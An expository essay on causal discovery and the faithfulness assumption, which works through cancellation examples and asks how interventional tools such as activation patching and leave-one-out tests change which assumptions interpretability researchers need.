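# Does full interventional access to neural networks remove the need for faithfulness assumptions?

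## Causal graphs, interventions and the faithfulness assumption

Causal discovery is a branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to work out which variables in a system cause which others. It usually uses passive data, such as hospital records or gene measurements, which researchers collect without changing the system. Passive data show which variables are associated, but inferring causes from them requires assumptions. One of the best known is faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the causal structure. It rules out cancellation, in which two or more real effects sum or average to zero, or nearly zero, so that a cause and its effect look unrelated.

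Unlike most systems studied with causal methods, a trained neural network gives researchers full interventional access. They can read every internal value, set any combination of them to any value and rerun the same input. Two lines of AI research depend on this access. In one, researchers look for circuits, which are subgraphs of a network's computation that are supposed to carry out a particular behaviour. In the other, they use causal experiments to decide which parts of a system count as agents. Whether either needs the faithfulness assumption, which was designed for passive data, depends on exactly what the assumption does, and explaining that requires a few definitions.

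### Structural causal models and hard interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In symbols, X = f(parents of X, U), where the parents are the direct causes and the noise U stands for everything the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill, with the noise left out for simplicity:

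- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the yes-or-no variables are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done.

The causal graph of a model has an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. Here, flame has arrows from gas level and igniter, and meat cooked has arrows from flame and meat on. The graph holds less information than the equations because it doesn't show that the igniter multiplies the gas level. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If we drop gas level, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame.

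A hard intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x regardless of its usual causes. It replaces the model's equation for X with X = x, leaves the other equations unchanged, and removes the arrows into X from the graph. Suppose someone performs do(flame = 1) by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting a low flame. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. If no one had touched the grill, a low flame would have been evidence that the gas was low. In genetics, a gene knockout is a hard intervention because it suppresses a gene's expression completely, whereas a knockdown only weakens the expression and leaves its usual causes at work.

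Interventions also define the arrows. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y for at least one fixed setting of all the other variables. Gas level is a direct cause of flame, even though changing it affects the flame only when someone has pressed the igniter.

### From independence to causes

The causal Markov condition connects the graph to the data. It implies that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give further information about it. Across many barbecues, once we know the flame and whether the meat was on, knowing the knob setting doesn't help us predict how the meat turned out. The condition provably holds in any acyclic model (one in which no variable causes itself, even indirectly) whose noise terms are mutually independent.

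D-separation is a graphical test that identifies every independence implied by the Markov condition. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a collider is a variable on the path where two arrowheads meet, like h in x → h ← y. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. If a set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and the Markov condition makes them independent given that set.

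Under the Markov condition, d-separation in the graph implies independence in the data, but the condition never implies that two variables are dependent. The faithfulness assumption is the converse. If two variables are independent in the data, given some set of others, then that set d-separates them in the graph. Suppose that records from a house show no relation between open windows and room temperature. Under the faithfulness assumption, opening a window has no effect on the temperature. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, use the same example to show how this inference can fail. If an open window makes the thermostat turn up the heating, and the heating exactly offsets the cold air, the temperature stays the same even though the window affects it both directly and through the heating.

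Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. For example, low air pressure causes both falling barometer readings and storms, so the two are correlated. A data set that includes barometer readings and storms but not air pressure violates causal sufficiency, and a method that assumes causal sufficiency may lead to the false conclusion that one causes the other.

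Even with all these assumptions, passive data are usually consistent with several graphs. The chains x → h → y and x ← h ← y and the fork x ← h → y imply the same independences, so no independence test can distinguish them. In the collider x → h ← y, x and y are independent but become dependent once h is known. Under the two assumptions, the collider is the only three-variable graph with that pattern, so discovery methods rely heavily on colliders.

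### A cancellation worked through

Take three variables, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are independent normal noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1:

- x = n₁
- h = 2x + n₂
- y = 3h − 6x + n₃

Here x causes y along two paths. Through h, a one-unit rise in x adds 2 × 3 = 6 to y. Directly, it takes 6 away. If we substitute the equation for h into the one for y, we get y = 3(2x + n₂) − 6x + n₃ = 3n₂ + n₃, and x has dropped out. The covariance of x and y is (−6 + 2 × 3) × Var(x) = 0. The two are uncorrelated, and in fact fully independent. The other correlations are far from zero:

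| Pair | True arrow | Correlation | Correlation with the third variable held known | Arrow a discovery method returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and h | x → h | 0.89 | 0.99 | x → h |
| h and y | h → y | 0.42 | 0.95 | y → h |
| x and y | x → y | 0 | −0.94 | none |

The last column follows from the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard discovery method that relies on independence tests. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then deletes the link between any two that are independent given some set of the others. The correlation of x and y is zero, so the algorithm deletes the link between them, even though x directly causes y with a coefficient of −6. This leaves x and y each linked only to h. Because x and y are independent without conditioning on h, the algorithm treats h as a collider and returns x → h ← y. This graph omits the arrow from x to y and reverses the one from h to y.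 According to this graph, intervening on h would not change y, but each unit added to h actually adds 3 to y.

Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) explain in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* that the cancelled triangle has exactly the same independences as a true collider, so no independence test can detect the failure, however much data is available. They trace the pattern to a 1976 example about birth control pills. The pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis, and the two effects could cancel out. Intervening on x alone does not reveal the failure either, because do(x = 0) and do(x = 1) give the same distribution of y. Detecting the missing arrow requires an experiment that also holds h fixed.

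Cancellation can also involve a hidden common cause. In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) describe a cause V₁ and an effect V₂ that share an unmeasured cause U. As an illustration, let U and V₁ both have variance 1, let V₁ = 0.5U + noise, and let V₂ = 2U − V₁ + noise. U contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the covariance of V₁ and V₂, and the real effect contributes −1, so V₁ and V₂ look independent. A single hard intervention is enough to reveal the effect here, because setting V₁ removes U's influence on it, and V₂ then falls by 1 for every unit added to V₁.

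The assumption can also fail without two paths. Marx and colleagues describe two fair coins and a third variable that records, with some noise, whether the coins differ. Each coin is a cause of the record, yet neither coin alone carries any information about it. This failure can still be detected, because the three variables are dependent when taken together. Boeken and colleagues add failures that arise from deterministic relations. If B is an exact copy of D, and D is a cause of both A and C, then knowing B makes A and C independent, although B does not block the path between them through D.

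### Is cancellation rare?

The standard defence of the faithfulness assumption is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved a version of this for discrete variables, and Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines had earlier proved one for linear models with normal noise. Any independence that the graph does not imply holds only where some polynomial in the model's parameters equals zero. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, its zeros have no volume, just as a sheet of paper without thickness takes up no space in a room. A finite graph has only finitely many such independences, so the zeros of all their polynomials together still have no volume. In the worked example, the polynomial is the direct coefficient plus the product of the two coefficients along the other path, and the values −6, 2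 and 3 make it exactly zero. If the coefficients were drawn from any smooth distribution, the probability of such an exact cancellation would be zero.

Boeken and colleagues extended the defence to much wider classes of model, showing that the distributions satisfying the assumption form an open and dense set. This means that an arbitrarily small change to a distribution can remove any exact violation, and that a distribution with no violation will still have none after a small enough change.

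Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, object that the argument gives no reason to choose the faithfulness assumption over the infinitely many others that also fail only on a set of zero volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the assumption more modestly, as a methodological rule for preferring a structure that implies an observed independence to one that merely allows it. This position seems easier to defend, though it doesn't guarantee that the preferred structure is the true one.

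Near-violations are a more practical worry, and Meek himself suggested that the interesting problems lay there. If the −6 in the worked example is changed to −5.9, the cancellation is no longer exact and faithfulness holds, but the correlation between x and y is only about 0.03. A standard test at the 5 per cent level needs close to 8,000 samples for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With a few hundred samples, the PC algorithm will usually still delete the arrow.

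*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) measures how common such cases are. It uses a stronger assumption, needed when data are finite, that every dependence the graph allows has a correlation above some minimum λ. This thickens each sheet into a slab with volume. There are many slabs, six even for the three-variable triangle, and they curve through the parameter space. In random graphs with ten variables and about two neighbours per variable, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the share of models with at least one dependence below the minimum was nearly 100 per cent for λ = 0.1, about 90 per cent for λ = 0.01 and about 70 per cent for λ = 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 with the same reliability as above takes nearly 80,000 samples.

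Some of these near-violations come from weak arrows rather than cancellation. To separate the two causes, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every coefficient kept well away from zero. Most of the near-violations disappeared in trees, where only one path joins any two variables. Their share hardly changed in graphs where one variable reaches another through many parallel intermediates, because large effects can still cancel there. For a graph of this kind with ten variables, their formula gives a share of at least 64 per cent even at λ = 0.001. This is a concern for neural networks, which have many parallel paths.

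Two features of the study limit how far its results generalize. The shares depend on the uniform distribution of coefficients, and would fall if most coefficients were large. The difficulty also arises because the algorithm is not given the order of the variables. Uhler and colleagues point out that with a known order, discovering the triangle would only require checking whether each coefficient is zero.

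Both sides of this exchange treat coefficients as random draws, but many systems do not get their coefficients that way. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) argues that cancelling paths occur by design in engineered and evolved systems. In its example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, which keeps C stable when A is suppressed. A cell with this buffer survives more disruptions, so selection pushes the coefficients towards values at which the two paths cancel, which a random draw would miss. *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters* (Andersen, 2013) had already made the same point about evolved mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium.

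In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) argues that self-regulating systems like the Watt governor violate the faithfulness assumption in a different way from cancelling paths, and that the traditional defences of the assumption do not cover them. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by adjusting its valve.

Natural compensation may well be rarely perfect, and some dependence may usually survive if the strength of compensation varies between individuals. Faithfulness would still be nearly violated, though, and *When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophical article on dynamical systems, points out that an extremely weak dependence may look the same as none in a finite sample. Training selects a network's weights too, so the defence that treats parameters as random draws is also weak for networks, and researchers have observed compensation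 inside trained ones.

### Two uses of one word

Interpretability researchers use "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the word this way when it describes a refinement that makes discovered circuits more faithful. Circuit faithfulness is a score that anyone can compute for a given circuit on given inputs, whereas the faithfulness assumption is a claim about how a whole causal graph relates to the independences in the data. In general, passive data cannot confirm that claim.

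A proposed circuit can miss real causes and still have perfect circuit faithfulness. Suppose the worked example were a tiny network, and someone proposed a circuit without x → h and x → y, the two arrows by which x acts. Its output would be 3n₂ + n₃, exactly that of the full model, so its circuit faithfulness would be perfect.

### A network's forward pass as a causal graph

The forward pass is the computation that turns a network's input into its output. Each internal value, or activation, is a function of earlier ones, so the pass is a structural causal model whose equations are already in the code. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the usual variables are the outputs of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and of multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. These components add their outputs to a running total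 called the residual stream, which later components read from, so almost every component has an arrow to almost every later one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections at around 10,000 for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The pass normally has no noise terms, so the input determines every activation, and the only randomness is in the choice of inputs. Networks are therefore full of the deterministic relations that cause problems for independence tests, which is a good reason to experiment on a network instead of only recording its activations.

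The basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another run and measures the change in output. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then repeat the Italian run with one attention head's output copied from the French run. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that head's output carries information about the country. In causal terms this is a hard intervention, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) writes it as one in do-notation. The patch can cover a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron. To compare patches, researchers often divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs. If the preference for "Paris" over "Rome" is 4 in the French run, −2 in the Italian run and 2.5 after the patch, the score is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A score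 near 1 means that the patch restores most of the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a failed patch, which gives a score near 0, does not prove the component irrelevant, since another circuit may do the same job or the copied value may not fit its new context.

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it, while path patching can target a single connection. To test the arrow from component i to component j, the researcher replaces i's output only where j reads it, and everything else that reads from i still receives the original. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of the connection on an input x as s(x) = M(original run) − M(run with that connection replaced), where M is a measure of the output, such as the preference for "Paris". In the worked example, raising the variable x by one unit for every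 reader changes y by 0, while raising it along the direct arrow alone changes y by −6. Path patching takes more compute because each connection needs its own forward pass, so for large networks researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. An epidemiologist with hospital records has no comparable test. This raises the question of what researchers still have to assume if they can intervene anywhere in a network.

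## What full access to a trained network makes unnecessary

With full interventional access, a researcher can run a network on any input, replace any set of its internal values with any numbers, and read every value that results. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example. On the input [0, 1], one hidden unit of a small network has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting that unit to 1.34 on the same input changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true". The result does not depend on chance, because the input and the intervention together determine every other value.

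This access combines several powers. Experimenters on cells or economies have most of them only in part, and some not at all.

| Power | In a trained network | In cells or an economy |
|---|---|---|
| Recording every value | Every activation, without noise, on as many inputs as the researcher can afford | Electrodes reach a small share of a brain's neurons, and statistical agencies survey a sample of firms |
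| Setting any value | Any number, in any component | Light can switch some neurons on or off; a central bank sets its own interest rate but not unemployment |
| Setting several values at once | Any combination | Knocking out several genes together can kill the cell |
| Altering one connection | One reader gets a new value, all others get the old one | A drug that disables a protein usually disables it for everything the protein acts on |
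| Replaying a run | Same input, same random seed | No one can rerun last year with a different tax rate |
| Reading the weights | The sign and strength of every connection | A brain's wiring diagram, where one exists, does not give the strengths |

Chris Olah, who reverse-engineers neural networks, drew most of these contrasts with neuroscience in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He adds that researchers in different places can study the same network, whereas every brain has different neurons and a neuroscientist soon loses access to the ones under study. Neuroscience does have some precise tools, such as optogenetics, which controls genetically targeted neurons with light. Researchers have used it to implant false memories (*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, 2025), but they cannot hold the activity of every other neuron in the brain fixed while they do so.

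Path patching, which alters a single connection, is more a convenience than a separate capability, because setting the values of components can give the same result. To change only what component j receives from component i, a researcher can set i to its new value, hold j's other inputs at their original values and record the value that j takes. The researcher then runs the network again with i back at its original value and j set to the recorded value. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) instead tests whether changing the weights at a node alters the network's predictions.

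Exact replay requires more than fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its pseudo-random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed controls only the sampling of words. Rounding can also vary between runs. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the hardware is processing together.

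The effect can be large enough to change a model's answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment in which researchers gave a large language model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

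Comparing a patched run with an unpatched one can therefore introduce a small error unless both are processed in batches of the same size and shape. Matching text does not rule out this error, because patching scores often come from token probabilities, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier work in which those probabilities varied between runs even when the text did not.

With that precaution, a researcher can compare the same run with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an untried intervention are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for one activation in one run, since the researcher can go back and try the intervention.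 Their caution fits claims about a concept such as honesty better, because no one has an independent label for the activations that represent it.

### The assumptions one by one

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that real data most obviously violate. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations inevitable, since no one can observe every variable. Interventions can avoid this problem. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt gives the example of wine and heart disease, which might be correlated because socio-economic status affects both. If an experimenter randomly assigns who drinks wine, status no longer influences drinking and cannot produce the correlation, even if no one has measured status.

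Two attention heads in the same layer may have correlated outputs because both read the same residual stream, but setting one head's output leaves the other unchanged. Recording every value also leaves no common cause unmeasured, but only if the variables are the individual activations. If a researcher summarises many activations in one number, whatever the summary leaves out becomes a hidden variable, and Eberhardt shows that hidden variables can prevent every hard intervention on the measured variables from revealing a direct cause.

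The code computes earlier layers before later ones, so researchers know the direction of causation without having to infer it from passive data, which often don't determine it. This works only if each variable belongs to one point in the computation. A variable that combines activations from layers 3 and 9, for example, comes neither before nor after one in layer 6.

The same ordering rules out cycles within a forward pass. Wages and prices have no such ordering, since each affects the other. During text generation, each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, but this creates no cycle if researchers treat the activations at each step as separate variables. A head's output at word 10 can affect its output at word 11 but not the reverse. Averaging the head's output over the whole text creates a cycle.

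Passive methods need large samples because of noise. When the direct coefficient in the worked example was −5.9, detecting the link between x and y took close to 8,000 samples. With replay, two runs are enough. If the noise terms n₂ and n₃ keep their values while x rises by one unit, y rises by exactly 6 − 5.9 = 0.1.

Sampling error returns when the claim is about an average over inputs. For scores between 0 and 1, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) as a sufficient number of runs on randomly drawn inputs to estimate the average to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence takes 738 runs, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400. The researcher must choose the number of runs in advance, because the guarantee fails if they keep checking the estimate and stop when it looks good.

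Removing the need for the faithfulness assumption takes more than the ability to set one value. In the original worked example, changing x alone does not change y. A researcher who can set several values at once can hold h fixed, raise x by one unit and see y fall by 6, which is the leave-one-out test. The researcher can also read this effect from the weights without running the network, since −6 appears in the equation for y. Neither method requires inferring a missing arrow from an independence, which is the inference the assumption is meant to justify. But someone who changes a single component, sees no change in the output and concludes that the two are unconnected is still relying on the assumption.

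### Why recordings alone would fail

A researcher who had only recordings of a network's activations would do very badly with independence tests. For example, a network might have three units in a row, where x is the input, h = 2x and y = 3h. There is a single path and no noise, so nothing can cancel. But once we know x, h is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so h and y are independent given x. This violates the faithfulness assumption, because the graph has an arrow from h to y. By the same reasoning, x and h are independent given y, which is another violation, and x and y are independent given h, which the graph does imply.

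Every link therefore has a third variable that seems to account for it. Even with a perfect independence test, the PC algorithm would delete the first two links it checked. It would keep the third link only because no linked variable remained to condition on, so which link survived would depend on the order of the tests.

One deterministic step can make a causal discovery algorithm delete a true link. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which only Y is an exact function of its cause. The PC algorithm wrongly deletes the link between Y and Z because they are independent given X. It also correctly deletes the link between X and Z because they are independent given Y, which leaves Z with no causes. In a full network, the input determines every activation, so if PC conditioned on the whole input, it would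 find every pair of activations independent and delete every link between them.

*From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) notes that deterministic variables, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, frequently violate faithfulness in practice, despite proofs that violations have zero volume. A forward pass consists entirely of such variables, so it falls into that zero-volume set by design, and the proofs don't help here.

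D-separation, written with a capital D, partly repairs the graphical test by taking account of known deterministic relations. Boeken and colleagues credit it to Geiger and colleagues (1990). *Factored space models* (2024) gives a case that D-separation does not cover. Let Y be the mean of several variables, and let Z be Y plus noise. Once we know the mean, the individual variables add no information about Z, and the mean adds none once we know the individual variables. Under d-separation, these two facts would together make Z independent of both the mean and the individual variables, but Z depends on the mean. So no causal graph over these variables has exactly the independences found in the data. Many networks, including GPT-2, compute such a mean in every layer when they normalise their activations.

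### Connections that exist and connections that matter

A researcher who can read the weights faces none of these difficulties, because "the compute graph is the causal graph", as a heading in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) puts it. That graph is also dense. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) observes that interventions on individual neurons reveal a causal link to all downstream neurons and so merely reproduce the architecture. Researchers therefore usually want to know whether a connection matters for a particular behaviour, on some set of inputs and by some measure, rather than whether it exists.

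Which neurons affect which can change completely from one set of inputs to another. Bleher built a small network by hand to sort points on a plane into four quadrants, then tested which neurons changed appreciably when others were suppressed by a shift in the input. Ten links passed the test in each quadrant, and no link passed in more than one, although the wiring was the same throughout. Shifting the input changes earlier neurons as well as later ones, so some of the links run backwards through the network and are not causal arrows in the strict sense. Untrained networks with random weights produced patterns of comparable size, so a rich pattern of links does not show that a network has learned anything.

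The choice of measure can also change the answer. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) revisited a published circuit for how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit included a feature (a pattern of activation with a recognisable role) that promotes the next item in a sequence. The circuit showed no connections into this feature, because the original analysis looked only for effects on the model's final prediction. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself in the same model, he found a chain running from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local effects, but warns that a graph containing all of them would be too large to interpret.

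Published claims often omit the inputs and the measure used. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. For instance, an experiment may show that a set of components affects a behaviour on the tested prompts, while the paper calls that set "the circuit" for the behaviour.

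### Does access settle everything?

There is a strong case that full interventional access removes the need for faithfulness assumptions. Mueller writes that researchers have "complete control over computation graphs", along with every value and connection in them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) grants that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. The weights show which connections exist. Once researchers specify the behaviour, the inputs, the measure and the values at which to hold everything else, they can run the network to get a number for how much a connection matters. If nothing is left to infer, the faithfulness assumption is unnecessary.

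The argument is sound for any fully specified question if researchers can run every experiment it requires. The main difficulty is the amount of computation. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which gives 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, different sets of heads to remove, before counting the choice of inputs. Mueller accepts that no one can test every combination of components. In practice, researchers run a tiny fraction of the possible experiments and infer the results of the rest, and cancellation can make those inferences wrong.

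## Testing for a direct cause with everything else held fixed

Two paths can cancel only if both are open. A researcher who fixes every variable except the possible effect closes all the indirect paths, so none of them can cancel the effect of the direct arrow. Philosophers have used this idea to define a direct cause, and AI researchers have turned it into an algorithm.

### Woodward's definition

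The philosopher James Woodward gives a widely discussed definition of a direct cause in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Relative to a set of variables V, X is a direct cause of Z if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Z, or the probabilities of Z's values, while other interventions hold every variable in V except X and Z at some value.

As with the gas grill, a variable counts as a direct cause if changing it makes a difference at even one setting of the other variables. Eberhardt illustrates the reason with a car that starts only if its fuel tank is full and its battery is charged. Filling the tank does nothing when the battery is flat, so a definition that required a difference at every setting would reject the tank as a direct cause. It would also reject the battery, because charging it does nothing when the tank is empty, and the motor would be left with no direct causes.

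As with the grill's knob, whether a cause in a transformer is direct depends on the chosen variables. If the variables are the outputs of the transformer's components, an attention head in layer 2 can be a direct cause of one in layer 5. If they also include the residual stream after layer 4, it can't be, because the later head reads only from that stream. The choice of variables therefore partly determines whether a network's graph looks like a dense web or a simple chain.

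An intervention can be "possible" in Woodward's sense even if nobody can carry it out, so he accepts the Moon's gravitation as a cause of the tides. In a trained network, however, researchers can carry out almost any single intervention included in the definition.

The definition does not include the faithfulness assumption. Eberhardt suspects that Woodward left it out deliberately, partly because interventions often reveal cancellations anyway, and partly because deterministic relations trivially violate the assumption. A definition that relied on it would not apply to such relations, including those in a network's forward pass.

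### The leave-one-out procedure

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe a discovery procedure that tests for direct causes in this way, and they use it as a step towards finding agents. It takes as input the distribution of the variables under every combination of hard interventions, and it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of arrows.
2. Take each variable V in turn as the possible effect.
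3. For each V, take each other variable W in turn as the possible cause.
4. Let Y stand for all the remaining variables.
5. Go through every combination of values y for Y, and every pair of values w and w′ for W.
6. Compare P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) with P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′)).
7. If the two distributions differ, add the arrow W → V.
8. After adding an arrow, stop testing this pair and move on to the next W.

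The arrows that remain at the end form the graph. In the car example, with the motor as V and the tank as W, the comparison shows no difference when the battery is flat but shows one when it is charged, so the procedure adds the arrow.

This test requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables so that no value of one rules out a value of another. A set containing both a layer's activations and their mean would break this rule, because the mean can't be 3 when every activation is 0.

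Their Lemma 1 is that the procedure returns the correct causal graph for any structural causal model, even one with cycles. In the one-line proof, they call the result "immediate from the definitions" of a structural causal model and a causal graph. Setting every variable except V replaces every equation except V = f(w, y, noise), and the graph has an arrow from W to V exactly when f depends on W. Cycles don't affect this, because V can't influence itself through variables that the researcher has fixed. The lemma has a gap when noise is present, since f can depend on W while the distribution of V stays the same. This can't happen in a forward pass without noise, where each distribution is a single value.

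Kenton and colleagues remark that all their causal graphs are "faithful (Pearl, 2009) by construction". Passive methods must assume faithfulness to infer a missing arrow from an independence. Kenton and colleagues don't need this assumption because they define an arrow to mean that one variable's equation responds to another, and the leave-one-out test measures that response.

The remark is too strong, though, if faithfulness has its usual meaning. In the worked example with x, h and y, their definition gives an arrow from x to y, yet the two are independent in passive data, which violates the faithfulness assumption. The construction guarantees only that each arrow stands for a real dependence in an equation. This is enough for the leave-one-out test, but it does not justify using any other experiment, such as one that changes x alone, to infer that an arrow is missing.

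### The test applied to the cancelled triangle

The three variables of the worked example give six ordered pairs to test, and each test leaves one variable over to hold fixed.

| Possible cause and effect | Held fixed | Equation still at work | Change in the effect per unit of the cause | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and h | y | h = 2x + n₂ | 2 | x → h |
| h and x | y | x = n₁ | 0 | none |
| x and y | h | y = 3h − 6x + n₃ | −6 | x → y |
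| y and x | h | x = n₁ | 0 | none |
| h and y | x | y = 3h − 6x + n₃ | 3 | h → y |
| y and h | x | h = 2x + n₂ | 0 | none |

Changing one variable at a time while holding the others fixed recovers the true graph, which the PC algorithm failed to do from passive data. With h fixed at 0, raising x from 0 to 1 moves the average of y from 0 to −6. With h fixed at 10, the average moves from 30 to 24. The change is −6 at any fixed value of h, so x directly causes y.

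### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A positive result of this test is stronger than a negative one. If changing x in one patched run changes y while everything else stays at its recorded values, the arrow from x to y exists, and no later experiment can overturn that. If y doesn't change, the test rules out an effect only for those two values of x and that setting of the other variables.

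In the triangle, one setting of h was also enough to show that there was no direct effect, but only because the equations are linear, so an effect is the same at every setting. Networks are not linear. Suppose a unit computes y = max(0, x + h − 5), using the ReLU function found in many networks. With h at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, raising x from 0 to 1 leaves y at 0. After these five results a researcher might well conclude that x has no effect on y, but with h at 4.5 the same change raises y from 0 to 0.5.

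Trying settings at random does not help in the worst case. Eighteen other binary variables have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings, and the effect may appear in only one of them. The researcher would then have to try 95 per cent of the settings, about 249,000, for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves a precise version of this asymmetry for classifiers with binary inputs. To prove that an input matters, it is enough to find two cases that differ only in that input and receive different predictions. Deciding that an input never matters is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Roughly, this means such a pair is quick to check once found, but no known method can always confirm in a reasonable time that none exists.

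The problem remains coNP-complete even for a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold T. Suppose all the weights are whole numbers and the input in question has a weight of 1. That input can change the output only if some subset of the other weights adds up to exactly T − 1. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem. So even someone who can read every weight of a single unit may be unable to tell whether one of its inputs ever affects the output.

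Testing a limited set of images can understate how much of each image a classifier needs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examined a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks were enough to recover every prediction, but 15 were necessary over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found a pair of images that received different predictions but could not be told apart without it. Simas could cover all possible images without running the classifier on each one because it was a decision tree. Its branches divide the images into boxes with one prediction each, so it is enough to compare the boxes in pairs, a shortcut that few networks offer.

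### The number of experiments

Showing that one variable is not a direct cause of another requires checking every setting of the remaining variables, so the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty binary variables form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and each pair has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings of the other 18 variables. A complete check therefore takes about 100 million comparisons. Many comparisons can share runs, which reduces the number of distinct experiments to about 10 million. That many could be run in practice on a small network.

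GPT-2 Small has 156 components, counting its 144 attention heads and 12 multilayer perceptrons. Suppose each could take only two values, its original output and its output from one other run. For any one pair of components, the other 154 would then have 2¹⁵⁴ possible settings, or about 2 × 10⁴⁶. Checking them all at a trillion comparisons per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

The known order of computation reduces the number of settings to test for early components. Testing for an arrow from a first-layer head into the first perceptron requires varying only the other 11 heads in that layer, which gives 2,048 settings. But the last perceptron has 155 components before it, so testing for an arrow from one of them still requires all 2¹⁵⁴ settings. Kenton and colleagues point out that faster procedures exist, but that these usually require further assumptions.

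Treating components as binary is also a drastic simplification. Each component of GPT-2 Small adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream at every position in the text. Kenton and colleagues assume that every variable has finitely many possible values, and the loop in step 5 depends on this because it goes through the values one by one. A vector of 768 32-bit numbers does have finitely many possible values, but there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ of them, so the lemma gives no practical help.

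### Proving absence from the weights

These numbers apply to a researcher who learns about connections only by running the network. Reading the weights can sometimes prove that a connection is absent, without any experiment. In the worked example, y does not appear in the equation for h, so there is no arrow from y to h at any setting. Similarly, if the weight joining two neurons is exactly zero, neither directly affects the other through that weight, whatever the rest of the network is doing.

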